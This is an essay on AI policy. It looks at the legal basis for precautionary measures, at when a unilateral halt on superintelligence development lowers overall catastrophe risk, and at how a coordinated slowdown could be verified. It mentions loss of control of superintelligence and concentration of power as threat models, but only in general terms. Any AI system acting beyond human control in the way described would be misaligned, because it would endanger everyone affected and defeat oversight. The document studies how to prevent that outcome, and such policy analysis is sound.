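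A legal duty to act would not require a halt. The European Court lets states choose their means and has said that they should regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues take this to mean the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, whether or not the benefits exceed the costs. On that reading, a government should prefer licensing to a halt if both would protect people equally well.

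The law gives less support to shifting the burden of proof. When Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that a precautionary approach doesn't reverse the burden. Druzin and colleagues favour reversing it for AI, but admit that doing so lacks sufficient international support.

They have a stronger case that the law permits precautions. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body held that a government may rely on a minority opinion if it comes from qualified and respected scientists. A government that restricted imports of AI could therefore cite Hinton and Bengio even if most experts disagreed with them. It would still need a proper risk assessment, since the EU lost an earlier case over hormones in beef because it lacked one.

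### Rivals who don't stop

A government that accepts this argument may still fear that caution will let a less careful rival take the lead. This concern applies most to a halt and hardly applies to research and incident reporting, because they don't slow anyone down much.

Suppose a careful country will build superintelligence first unless it stops, and its system has a probability c of causing a catastrophe. If it stops, there is a chance s that its rival stops too. Otherwise the rival builds a system with a probability r of catastrophe. Stopping reduces the overall risk if

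(1 − s) × r < c, which means s > 1 − c/r.

| Risk if the careful country builds | Risk if the rival builds | Chance that the rival also stops must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 20% | 90% |

Bengio answers the objection by saying that an uncontrolled superintelligence wouldn't respect any border. His answer fits the first row. If nobody knows how to control such a system, careful developers are about as likely to lose control of it as careless ones, and even a small chance of persuading the rival to stop too makes stopping worthwhile. The last row applies to someone who thinks careful developers can cut the risk to a tenth, and that person should be very reluctant to stop alone. People who make the objection are therefore often assuming that their own side has made progress on control.

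The formula leaves out what a rival might do with a superintelligence it does control. Bengio can't dismiss this concern, since he told the Security Council that concentration of power is one of three global threats from AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The formula also leaves out the possibility that racing makes the careful country less careful, which would bring c closer to r and make stopping more attractive.

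Bengio answered at the UN that the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices, many of them made by companies. He said that companies claim they would slow down if they could, and that they can, but that "we shouldn't count on it." He therefore wants governments to bind every company and country at once. This answers the objection to stopping alone, but it assumes that governments can reach and enforce such an agreement.

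Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They think a coalition could watch the rest of the world because advanced chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist yet.

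Scientists in rival countries agree on some policies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes a joint statement in which they recommend that governments require registration of models above a certain level of capability, track incidents and make developers undergo independent audits. The scientists didn't ask for a halt in that statement, and governments have not agreed to one, but registration and audits would also help governments verify a halt if they later wanted one.

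Some people in the industry want to prepare for a slowdown without starting one yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that people who signed a July 2026 letter on the pace of AI "don't want a pause", but that the companies want to be able to slow down later with support from a third party. Developing ways to verify a slowdown would take years of work on chips and inspections. Governments could begin that work now without deciding whether a slowdown will be necessary.
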